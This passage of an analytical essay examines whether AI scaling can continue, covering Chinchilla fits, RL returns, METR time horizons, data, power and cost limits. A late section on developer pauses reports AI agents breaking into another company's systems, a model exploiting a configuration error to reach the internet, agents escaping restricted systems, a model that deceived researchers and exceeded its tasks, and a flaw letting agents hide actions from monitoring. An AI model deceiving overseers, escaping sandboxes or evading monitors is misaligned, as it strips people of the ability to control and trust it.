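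The Chinchilla formula has needed correction too. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) re-estimated it and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped early and that the reported uncertainty was too small. The 2022 paper gave an 80 per cent range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that governs how fast the best model size grows with compute, which is implausibly narrow for a few hundred training runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* also warns that the rounded constants bias predictions. If α and β both shifted by 0.005, which rounding to two decimal places could hide, and the other constants stayed the same, Chinchilla's predicted loss would move by up to 0.036, or half the gain from ten times the compute.

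The floor also depends on the text used. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to models trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. With the fitted constants, the floor is 1.87, and the predicted loss for a model of Chinchilla's size is 2.02, or 1.97 with ten times the compute. The worked example is therefore more reliable for the shape of the curve than for the exact loss of any model.

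Chinchilla's practical advice, to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, has held up better than the constants in its formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds the advice robust and explains that the best ratio hardly changes as compute grows because the exponents α and β are nearly equal. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that this ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A company with many users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text, because each answer then costs less to produce. Commercial developers often depart from the ratio on purpose, and someone who judges their progress by training loss alone will miss the savings.

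### Predictions made in advance

Anyone can fit a curve to old results, so a prediction counts for more if the developer made it before the result was known. The best-known example is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss on internal code excluded from the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models trained by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report, it made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and the final loss was very close to the curve.

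This result was impressive because extrapolating over four orders of magnitude leaves a lot of room for error. It is hard to check, though, since OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or compute. It may also reflect selection, because a company whose forecast had failed would have had less reason to publish it. The Chinchilla experiment is easier to inspect. In one of its three methods, the largest experiments used nearly 200 times less compute than Gopher, yet they gave a useful prediction for Gopher's budget. But Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at full scale, and they noticed a slight curve in results that their formula treats as a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

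Such a curve matters more the further one extrapolates. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a modified version on several collections of training runs. In one collection, the Chinchilla formula accounted for 99.5 per cent of the variation, but its error was about three times as large for models far outside the fitted range as for models within it. When the formula was fitted to a more restricted selection of runs, the error was about four times as large. The modified formula did better in both cases, although its errors also grew with distance from the fitted range.

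A developer can manage these errors by refitting the law after each new generation and extrapolating only one step. Investors who finance data centres for several generations ahead have to extrapolate further, where the formula is least accurate.

### From lower loss to useful ability

Even a perfect forecast of loss would not be enough to predict which tasks a model could do. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, the same on two, and worse on four, including formal logic and college mathematics. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a general pattern in which average loss can follow a smooth power law while some tasks improve steadily, others level off, and a few get worse as models grow.

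One reason is the way people score tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, a 2024 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, found that a model's score on multiple-choice questions depends on the probability it gives to the particular wrong answers on offer as well as to the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 30 per cent and each wrong answer 20 per cent, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the right answer 40 per cent but one wrong answer 45 per cent, so it gets the question wrong even though it is better at predicting the correct text. Loss on the correct text doesn't measure the probability of each wrong answer, so a forecast from loss alone can miss the change.

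*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, a 2025 paper by Nicholas Lourie and two colleagues, collected earlier results on many tasks and found that ability followed a simple, predictable relation to loss in only 39 per cent of cases. Small changes in the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely. This is a serious problem for predicting whether the next model will be able to do a given job, but less so for the claim that it will be better overall, because irregularities on single tasks can average out.

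OpenAI had similarly mixed results predicting GPT-4's performance. The company also used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, and its forecasts were good for most of them. But on one reasoning task, larger models had done steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend and did much better.

In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed observational scaling laws, which use existing models to predict performance without training new ones. They reduced the benchmark scores of around 100 released models to a few underlying abilities, then related performance on each new task to those abilities. After they accounted for differences in how efficiently developers turn compute into ability, tasks that had seemed to jump unpredictably followed smooth S-shaped curves. Developers can use the method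 to estimate how a model with given abilities will perform on a related test. It is less useful to investors, who ask how much ability the next billion dollars will buy.

Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to extend the learning curves of other models instead of looking for a single formula. On 66 tasks, its accuracy forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. The network also worked on model families it had not seen before. An average error of two points is small, but the network learned from openly available models, and a few points matter more for a product that has to be reliable than for a quiz.

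For companies that build products, it is more useful to know what a given training budget will deliver after all the later stages of training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar compute still differ considerably in reasoning and in following instructions. Training data, model design and testing methods all contribute. Scaling laws therefore predict loss well and average ability fairly well, but they don't tell a firm when its particular task will become possible. Expert-systems companies lost money because of that kind of uncertainty.

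### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Hoffmann's formula describes pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since late 2024, developers have relied increasingly on two other uses of compute. One is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it based on its scores. The other is inference compute, which lets a model spend longer on an answer, usually by writing out its reasoning first. Neither has much to do with the loss on ordinary text, so researchers have had to measure their returns separately.

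Khatri and colleagues did this for RL in 2025, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 hours of work by graphics processors. They found that the share of tasks a model solves follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling:

R = R₀ + (K − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

R₀ is the share of tasks the model solved at the start, K the ceiling, C the RL compute, M the compute that brings the model halfway to the ceiling, and s the steepness of the curve. In an invented example, a model starts at 20 per cent, the ceiling is 60 per cent and s is 1. At the halfway point it solves 40 per cent of the tasks. Ten times as much compute raises that by about 16 points, to 56 per cent, and another tenfold increase adds less than 4 points, bringing it to 59.6 per cent.

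Some choices about the training method changed the ceiling, while others mainly changed how fast a model approached it. With their best method, Khatri and colleagues successfully predicted the rest of a 100,000 processor-hour run from its early part. RL can therefore be predictable in the same sense as pretraining. This predictability has both benefits and drawbacks for investors, because a curve with a ceiling can show in advance that more compute won't help and that the developer needs a better method or harder tasks.

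The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord is more critical. His 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* examines charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. The charts showed scores on a mathematics competition rising with the logarithm of compute. By Ord's reading, raising the score from about 20 to 80 per cent took roughly 100 times the inference compute or roughly 10,000 times the RL training compute. That is 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in inference compute and 15 for each tenfold increase in RL training compute.

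Ord attributes the rapid progress after 2024 to developers starting from a very small amount of RL. They could multiply it many times without adding much to their total costs, because most of the money still went to pretraining. Once RL takes up a large share of the budget, another tenfold increase means spending several times as much overall. His argument about costs is sound, but the rates come from one competition and one early model, and later training methods may be more efficient. If he is right, progress should slow after the cheap increases run out.

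Inference compute has a different drawback, which is that a developer pays for it each time someone asks a question, whereas it pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its users. If a model needs 100 times the compute to reach a higher score, the developer has to pay for that much compute again for the next customer. Developers of language models avoided much of the cost that expert systems had for each new subject, but heavy use of inference compute brings back a cost that grows with every sale. Falling prices for computing can offset it.

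RL also works best where a computer can check the answer, as with code and mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two recent tests that required judgement. In one, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tests cannot settle how far the gains from RL spread, but they suggest that a forecast based on coding scores will be too optimistic for some other kinds of work.

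### Progress by the calendar

Scaling laws relate performance to compute. Many charts people cite about the present boom show performance over time instead, so they mix the effects of more compute, better methods and more researchers.

The broadest of these is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds from more than three dozen benchmarks, with at least four scores required for each model. Combining benchmarks allows the index to compare models even after old tests have become too easy, assuming the scores reflect some shared ability. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

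Epoch AI calculates that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though it warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. A later Epoch AI analysis puts the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with only 6 for models without the new reasoning methods. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year since GPT-5. Up to that point, the index showed no sign of a stall or of the slowdown that Ord's argument implies.

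The pace of progress doubled in 2024, which is good for the industry but weakens the claim that progress is predictable. The increase coincided with reasoning models and RL, and no one could have predicted it from the Chinchilla formula. If new methods can speed up progress, a lack of further ones could slow it again.

METR measures something easier to picture. Its 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR's staff time people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, have models attempt the same ones, and fit a curve that relates success to the logarithm of human time. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50 per cent. In the estimates that METR (2026) published in January 2026, it was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later reduced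 some recent values by up to a fifth. The pace depends a great deal on where one starts counting:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth over a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

All three fits describe the past reasonably well, but extending them by two years gives forecasts that differ by more than a factor of twenty. METR's current tasks also can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview has already reached at least that level, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new results. Above 16 hours, the chart can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

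An independent analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves are less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raises them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual testers would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the doubling time too.

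Equal multiples of the time horizon may also not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from 3 to 30 minutes with little improvement in the model, whereas going from 30 minutes to 5 hours was much harder. Part of the leap after GPT-4 was probably an artefact of this flat stretch. By the same reasoning, the growth from one hour to over five hours during 2025 reflects more improvement than the multiple alone would indicate.

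METR's tasks also differ from ordinary work, because a test suite needs tasks with clear instructions and a checkable result, and much office work has neither. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that models handle much shorter tasks in practice, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Workplace data are also biased, since employees choose which tasks to give to AI. But Naam's comparison is more relevant to investors, because customers pay for the messy tasks as well. It is evidence that the forecasts were too high, but it does not show that progress had stopped.

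METR has tried to address some of these problems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. The abilities it could measure were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding.

### What the trends assume about spending

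A trend plotted against date continues only if whatever drove it continues. Developers kept adding compute throughout the period both charts cover, so extending either line assumes that they will keep increasing their budgets or that better methods will make up the difference. Limits on data, chips and power could also disrupt either trend.

By comparing models of similar ability, Epoch AI estimated that better software reduces the training compute needed to reach a given level about sixfold each year. If a laboratory also quadrupled its compute every year, to take an illustrative figure, its effective compute, which combines both gains, would grow 24-fold a year. Software would supply about 56 per cent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If a financial bust then froze the laboratory's budget, progress would slow by a little under half. The laboratory would have to cut its compute to a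 sixth to cancel a year of software improvement. A fall in investment could therefore slow AI considerably without stopping it.

Recent evidence from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also suggests that methods matter. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to Anthropic's researchers using AI in their work.

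This is best treated as provisional. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the report on trust. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR thinks the true acceleration could be between 1.3 and 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. The figures also include models that Anthropic had not released, which may explain why the public index shows no similar jump.

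If METR is right, training compute explains less of the recent progress than the usual argument from scaling laws assumes, and progress has a second source that a cut in training budgets would not directly remove. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, though METR had changed its mind several times during the review and was not confident about this. But a laboratory that lost its funding would have less help from AI assistants and run fewer experiments to find better methods, because both need compute. Epoch's sixfold estimate comes from years when money was plentiful, and better software might arrive more slowly in a bust.

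## Could scaling stall on data, compute, power or cost?

A scaling law predicts how much loss will fall if a developer adds text and compute, but not whether enough text exists or whether anyone can supply and pay for the machines. Published estimates suggest that human-written text and electricity will both run short around the end of the decade, and that growth in compute is more likely to slow than to stop suddenly. How much that would slow AI progress depends on how well better methods can replace compute, and estimates of this differ by a factor of twenty.

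### The supply of text

Under Chinchilla's rule, a developer who uses 100 times the compute needs ten times the text. The best-known estimate of how much text exists comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), later revised with figures from 2024. It multiplies the 250 billion or so web pages in Google's index by roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text per page, then counts one token for every four bytes. The median is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

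Much of that text is too poor to use. Villalobos and colleagues think developers can keep 10–40 per cent of it without hurting the model. Developers can also train on the good text several times, which has the same effect as having three to five times as much of it. The two adjustments nearly cancel and leave an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest known datasets in 2024 held 10–15 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4 times a year. At that rate, 15 trillion becomes 400 trillion in just under four years. The paper's median estimate is that developers will use up the stock in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. That would happen about a year earlier if developers train smaller models on extra text to make answers cheaper.

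If web text ran out, the dataset would stop growing, but the model could still get larger. In Hoffmann's formula, the data penalty would stay constant while the size penalty kept falling. With the 2022 constants, 400 trillion tokens give a data penalty of about 0.03, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla. This extrapolates far beyond the training runs used to fit the formula, but it suggests that most of the benefit of more web text will have arrived by the time the text runs out.

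Some replacements for web text are impractical. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Training on private messages and closed social networks would delay the shortage by about a year and a half and seriously violate people's privacy.

Synthetic data, or model-written text used to train other models, is more promising. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by early 2024. Repeated training on such output can make a model's writing less varied and less realistic, though mixing in human text helps. Like RL, synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answers. Villalobos and colleagues conclude that human text alone cannot sustain scaling beyond this decade, but that developers will probably find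 a way round the shortage. In 2023 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, estimated a 10 per cent chance that a lack of data would stall scaling.

Developers have since moved to RL, which needs tasks and ways of scoring them, so the shortage shifts from text to tasks. A program can generate millions of coding exercises, but in law or medicine a specialist may have to write each task and explain what a good answer looks like. The same kind of labour made expert systems expensive, though the developer of a language model pays for it once and can sell the result to every customer.

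### Chips and power

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses an estimate that training compute for notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. To keep this up, developers need ever more chips, and each chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Three companies make most of this memory, and a new factory takes years to build. In December 2025 one of them, Micron, announced that it would stop selling its Crucial brand of memory to consumers so that it could supply larger customers. Memory shortages raise prices and delay orders, but they also give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, so the shortages are unlikely to be permanent.

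Electricity may be harder to get. A company can build a data centre faster than a utility can plan and build the transmission lines to serve it. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that developers could probably do a training run of about 2×10^29 FLOP by 2030, with power as the tightest limit and chips the next tightest. Villalobos and colleagues give about 5×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. If training compute grows 4.1 times a year from there, it reaches about 2.4×10^29 FLOP after six years. On these figures, the trend can continue until roughly 2030, when it would reach Epoch's estimated limit.

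Developers can generate power on site or split a training run between several places, at extra cost. But training uses the same chips and electricity as serving customers, and competition for them has grown since 2024 because reasoning models use much more compute per answer. A developer that is short of power may have to choose between training its next model and serving the current one.

Compute growth could also slow as projects get larger. The Epoch researchers Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in 2025 that larger projects take longer to finish. A company can order a small cluster and use it within months, but a site that draws as much power as a city needs land, a grid connection and equipment with long waiting lists. Backers may also want to see returns from one project before they pay for the next.

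### What the next tenfold increase costs

Computing gets cheaper over time, so getting ten times the compute takes less than ten times the money. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the largest models had risen about 2.4 times a year, well below the growth in compute. If both rates continue, each tenfold increase in compute takes about 20 months and multiplies the cost by about four. After three such increases, or roughly five years, a developer that started with a $1 billion training run would be spending about $70 billion on one. In the Chinchilla example, those three increases lowered the loss by 0.16 in total.

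The final training run is also a small part of the total cost. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments, and one published estimate puts final training runs at about a tenth of the total. If that ratio held, a $70 billion run would imply research spending of around $700 billion, roughly the annual sales of one of the world's largest companies. A few more years of growth are conceivable, but spending growth has to slow well before reaching that level unless AI revenue becomes enormous or computing gets cheaper much faster.

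### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Y is the time horizon and C is training compute. A measures the quality of the methods, so doubling A makes each unit of compute as useful as two were before. E is the compute spent on experiments. In the second equation, experiments improve the methods. λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

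If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the methods end up improving λ/β times as fast as that compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experimental compute grow together. Since the time horizon and compute had both grown at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they infer that the horizon is a power of effective compute. With ε as the exponent, this gives:

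growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The paper estimates ε at 0.454 and takes λ/β as about 0.95 from earlier work on OpenAI, so the time horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute on a logarithmic scale. If a laboratory quadruples its compute each year, the horizon doubles about every seven months, close to METR's long-run trend. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon takes about 14 months to double.

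In this model, a compute freeze would slow progress more than a calculation with a fixed rate of software improvement implies. The laboratory's training runs would stop growing at once. Its methods would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year because compute for experiments would stay constant, and software progress would eventually be much slower.

The paper applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, reported by The Information in September 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 per cent success seven years later than the trend implies. Distant milestones are delayed most because more of the progress towards them would have to happen at the slower pace.

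To check the assumption about ε, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family use nearly the same methods, so most of the difference between them should come from compute. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation, or 95 per cent after a correction for how much text each model had seen. But the line seemed to flatten at the top. When the researchers allowed for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50 per cent success grew from two years to seven. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks and do not consider the test decisive.

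The larger problem is that the time horizon has doubled more than twice as fast since 2024 as it has over METR's whole series. Unless research compute accelerated as sharply, something the model leaves out has become important. The paper's dates are therefore less reliable than its central point, that cutting compute also slows the development of better methods.

### How much better methods could make up

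Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year. An older study of language-model loss estimated it at about 2.8. Whitfill and colleagues get about 3.5 from time horizons, with a 95 per cent interval from about 2 to 37. Epoch AI's main estimate from benchmark scores is 6, while its direct comparisons of individual models gave annual factors between 2 and 400, with a median of about 10. The researcher Aaron Scher argued in late 2025 that the figure might be as high as 60 for developers catching up with what others have already achieved.

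The table shows what each figure would mean for a laboratory that had been quadrupling its compute every year and then had to stop. The last column is the share of its growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, that would remain if software kept improving at the same rate.

| Estimate | Yearly saving in compute | Growth that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Older study, as cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.8 times | 43% |
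| Whitfill and colleagues, from time horizons | 3.5 times | 47% |
| Epoch AI, from benchmark scores | 6 times | 56% |
| Epoch AI, from direct comparisons | 10 times | 62% |
| Scher, for catching up | 60 times | 75% |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest figure is based on loss, which leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, so it misses most of the gains from RL. Developers who are catching up can copy published methods and train on the answers of better models, which does not help the leading developer. Epoch AI calls direct comparisons between models quite unreliable. If one model matches another that came out a month earlier and used a fifth of the compute, carelessly compounding that gain over twelve months gives an improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million times, a year.

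All the figures in the last column may be too high for a long freeze. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that two changes could account for most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023. One was the move from an older kind of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and data. Both save more compute in large models than in small ones. Much of the progress may therefore have come from a few ideas that save more compute as budgets grow, rather than from a steady stream of new ones. If budgets stopped growing, that part of the progress would stop too.

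### Whether AI can do the research

AI systems might make up for missing compute by finding better methods faster than people can. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to researchers' use of AI. OpenAI has classified GPT-6.2 Astra as its first public model at the "High" level for AI self-improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the tests behind this decision. In one, the model writes code to make a calculation run faster on an OpenAI chip. In another, called NanoGPT, it tries to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy, and thezvi describes its gain on this test as a huge jump. Faster code and shorter training runs let a laboratory short of compute do more with the machines it has.

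The main objection is that research also needs experiments, which require compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the only bottleneck, which rules out rapid self-improvement. When they add human labour to the model, halving the growth of compute slows growth in the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50, so more staff would help only a little.

The version of the formula with labour gives research labour about two-thirds of the weight and experimental compute one-third. If compute for experiments stopped growing, a laboratory that still wanted its methods to improve 3.5-fold a year would need its effective research labour to grow about sevenfold a year. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. AI agents could supply some of the difference, especially while they are new, but they run on the same scarce chips. The formula also assumes that clever analysis can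 replace experiments, and there must be a limit to how far it can.

The index scores are also inconclusive. thezvi notes that on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index, it is hard to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra is on or above the trend. On Epoch's version, it was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic had been behind, so part of its apparent acceleration may come from catching up and from putting more resources into the abilities the index measures. AI assistance probably speeds up research now, but whether it could replace compute is unknown, because the leading laboratories have used AI heavily only while their budgets were growing.

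### Earlier claims of a stall

People have announced the end of scaling several times since 2022. In March of that year, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. He argued that scaling laws were observed regularities that might not last, and that they described how well models predict words, not how well they understand or whether they are truthful. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols of older AI. GPT-4, which OpenAI released a year later, was far better than its predecessors at exams and programming. Language models still assert falsehoods, as Marcus complained, and their use of calculators and code draws partly on the hybrid he recommended. But larger networks kept gaining abilities, contrary to what his title suggested.

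The reports of November 2024 were narrower and more accurate. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its developer service within five months. By then, the company had turned to reasoning models, and progress on Epoch's index had sped up.

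The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 revived the argument. Many users had expected another leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and commentators asked whether AI had plateaued. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, so the model was a poor test of whether more compute still helped.

Three months later, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an age of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025 and that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with much bigger computers. He doubted that 100 times more scale would transform everything, and he thought models generalised much worse than people. He thought the field was short of new ideas more than machines, though he did not claim that improvement had stopped.

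Scores on hard tests rose quickly in the following year. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few before-and-after pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The best systems scored about 3 per cent in May 2025 and over 90 per cent in July 2026. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5 per cent when the benchmark launched in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The correction means the two scores are not quite comparable, but it cannot account for such a large gap.

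ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's successor to ARC-AGI-2, puts a model into small games without instructions. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.5 per cent. In September the foundation measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent with the standard software it uses for every developer's models, and at 99.9 per cent with software that included OpenAI's own tools for managing long sessions, so a result can depend heavily on the software around the model. OpenAI quotes the foundation's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

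These results rule out a general halt in 2025 or 2026, at least for problems with answers that a computer can check. They do not show that pretraining has regained its earlier returns, since RL and longer thinking contributed a lot to the gains. The newspapers were largely right when they reported that pretraining was giving smaller gains, as Hoffmann's formula predicts, but this did not mean that progress had stopped.

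The next warning that scaling will stall could be right even though earlier ones were wrong. The 1984 warnings of an AI winter also came early, before the downturn. After the disappointments of 2024, developers could turn to reinforcement learning (RL) while it was still cheap to expand. If RL reaches its limits, they will need another method that is cheap to expand, or much larger budgets.

### Pauses that developers chose

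In 2026 developers also began to slow down on purpose. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards OpenAI found signs that its next model, Astra, could carry out advanced cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. It said the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, and its *Path to Astra* classified the model's cyber abilities as "Critical" on 1 September. Anthropic disclosed in a post on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier RL environments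 for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company set teams of agents to break out of its restricted systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

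OpenAI also gave up a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and expected to be much better at working without human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported from a Wall Street Journal article that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying that the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

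Model releases had picked up again by early December. OpenAI had intended to release GPT-6.1 at some point in October, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra two to seven weeks later, on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding work with fewer output tokens. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, priced a fifth below Fable 5.1, and Google completed its Gemini 4 range on 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

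OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the inference compute of the work it covers. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. If a laboratory that quadrupled its compute each year had the same overhead on all its work, it would lose the equivalent of about seven weeks of growth. Research models have also lost internet access, and it is hard to estimate how much that slows them down.

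Nothing like this happened in the earlier cycles. DARPA abandoned its vehicle project because it had lost faith in the results, whereas OpenAI held back models partly because they could do too much. Such a pause leaves the method intact, and work can resume once the safeguards are ready. But developers must still pay for idle chips and buildings, so a year's pause could do financial damage that a two-week pause did not. A longer pause is possible. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the groups that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they reported in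 October.

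## Are today's systems general enough not to depend on one application?

Language models can do a far wider range of work than any earlier AI system, but developers' income from them comes from a narrower range. Programming drove much of Anthropic's growth in early 2026, and most other uses depend on the same few models. Generality removes much of the cost of entering a new subject, which badly hurt the expert-systems companies, but it does less to protect developers from a failure that affects every subject at once.

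### What generality should change

A developer can spread the cost of one general model over many uses, whereas an expert-systems firm had to pay for new rules each time. In a hypothetical case where three in ten new uses succeed, a firm that spends $5 million on each of ten uses needs about $17 million from each success to cover its $50 million cost. A developer that spends $50 million on a model and $500,000 on each of a hundred uses spends $100 million in total, but needs only about $3.3 million from each of its thirty successes. The developer can therefore survive many failures and serve small markets, provided that each new use stays cheap.

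Economists call a technology with such wide uses a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term its usual definition in *General Purpose Technologies*, a 1995 paper whose examples include the steam engine and the semiconductor. Such a technology spreads to many industries, keeps improving, and makes its users' research and invention more productive. The last property creates a feedback loop: better electric motors lead factories to design better machines, those machines raise demand for motors, and that demand funds further improvements to the motors. But each industry ignores the benefit its purchases bring to others, so Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected investment to be too low and to come too late.

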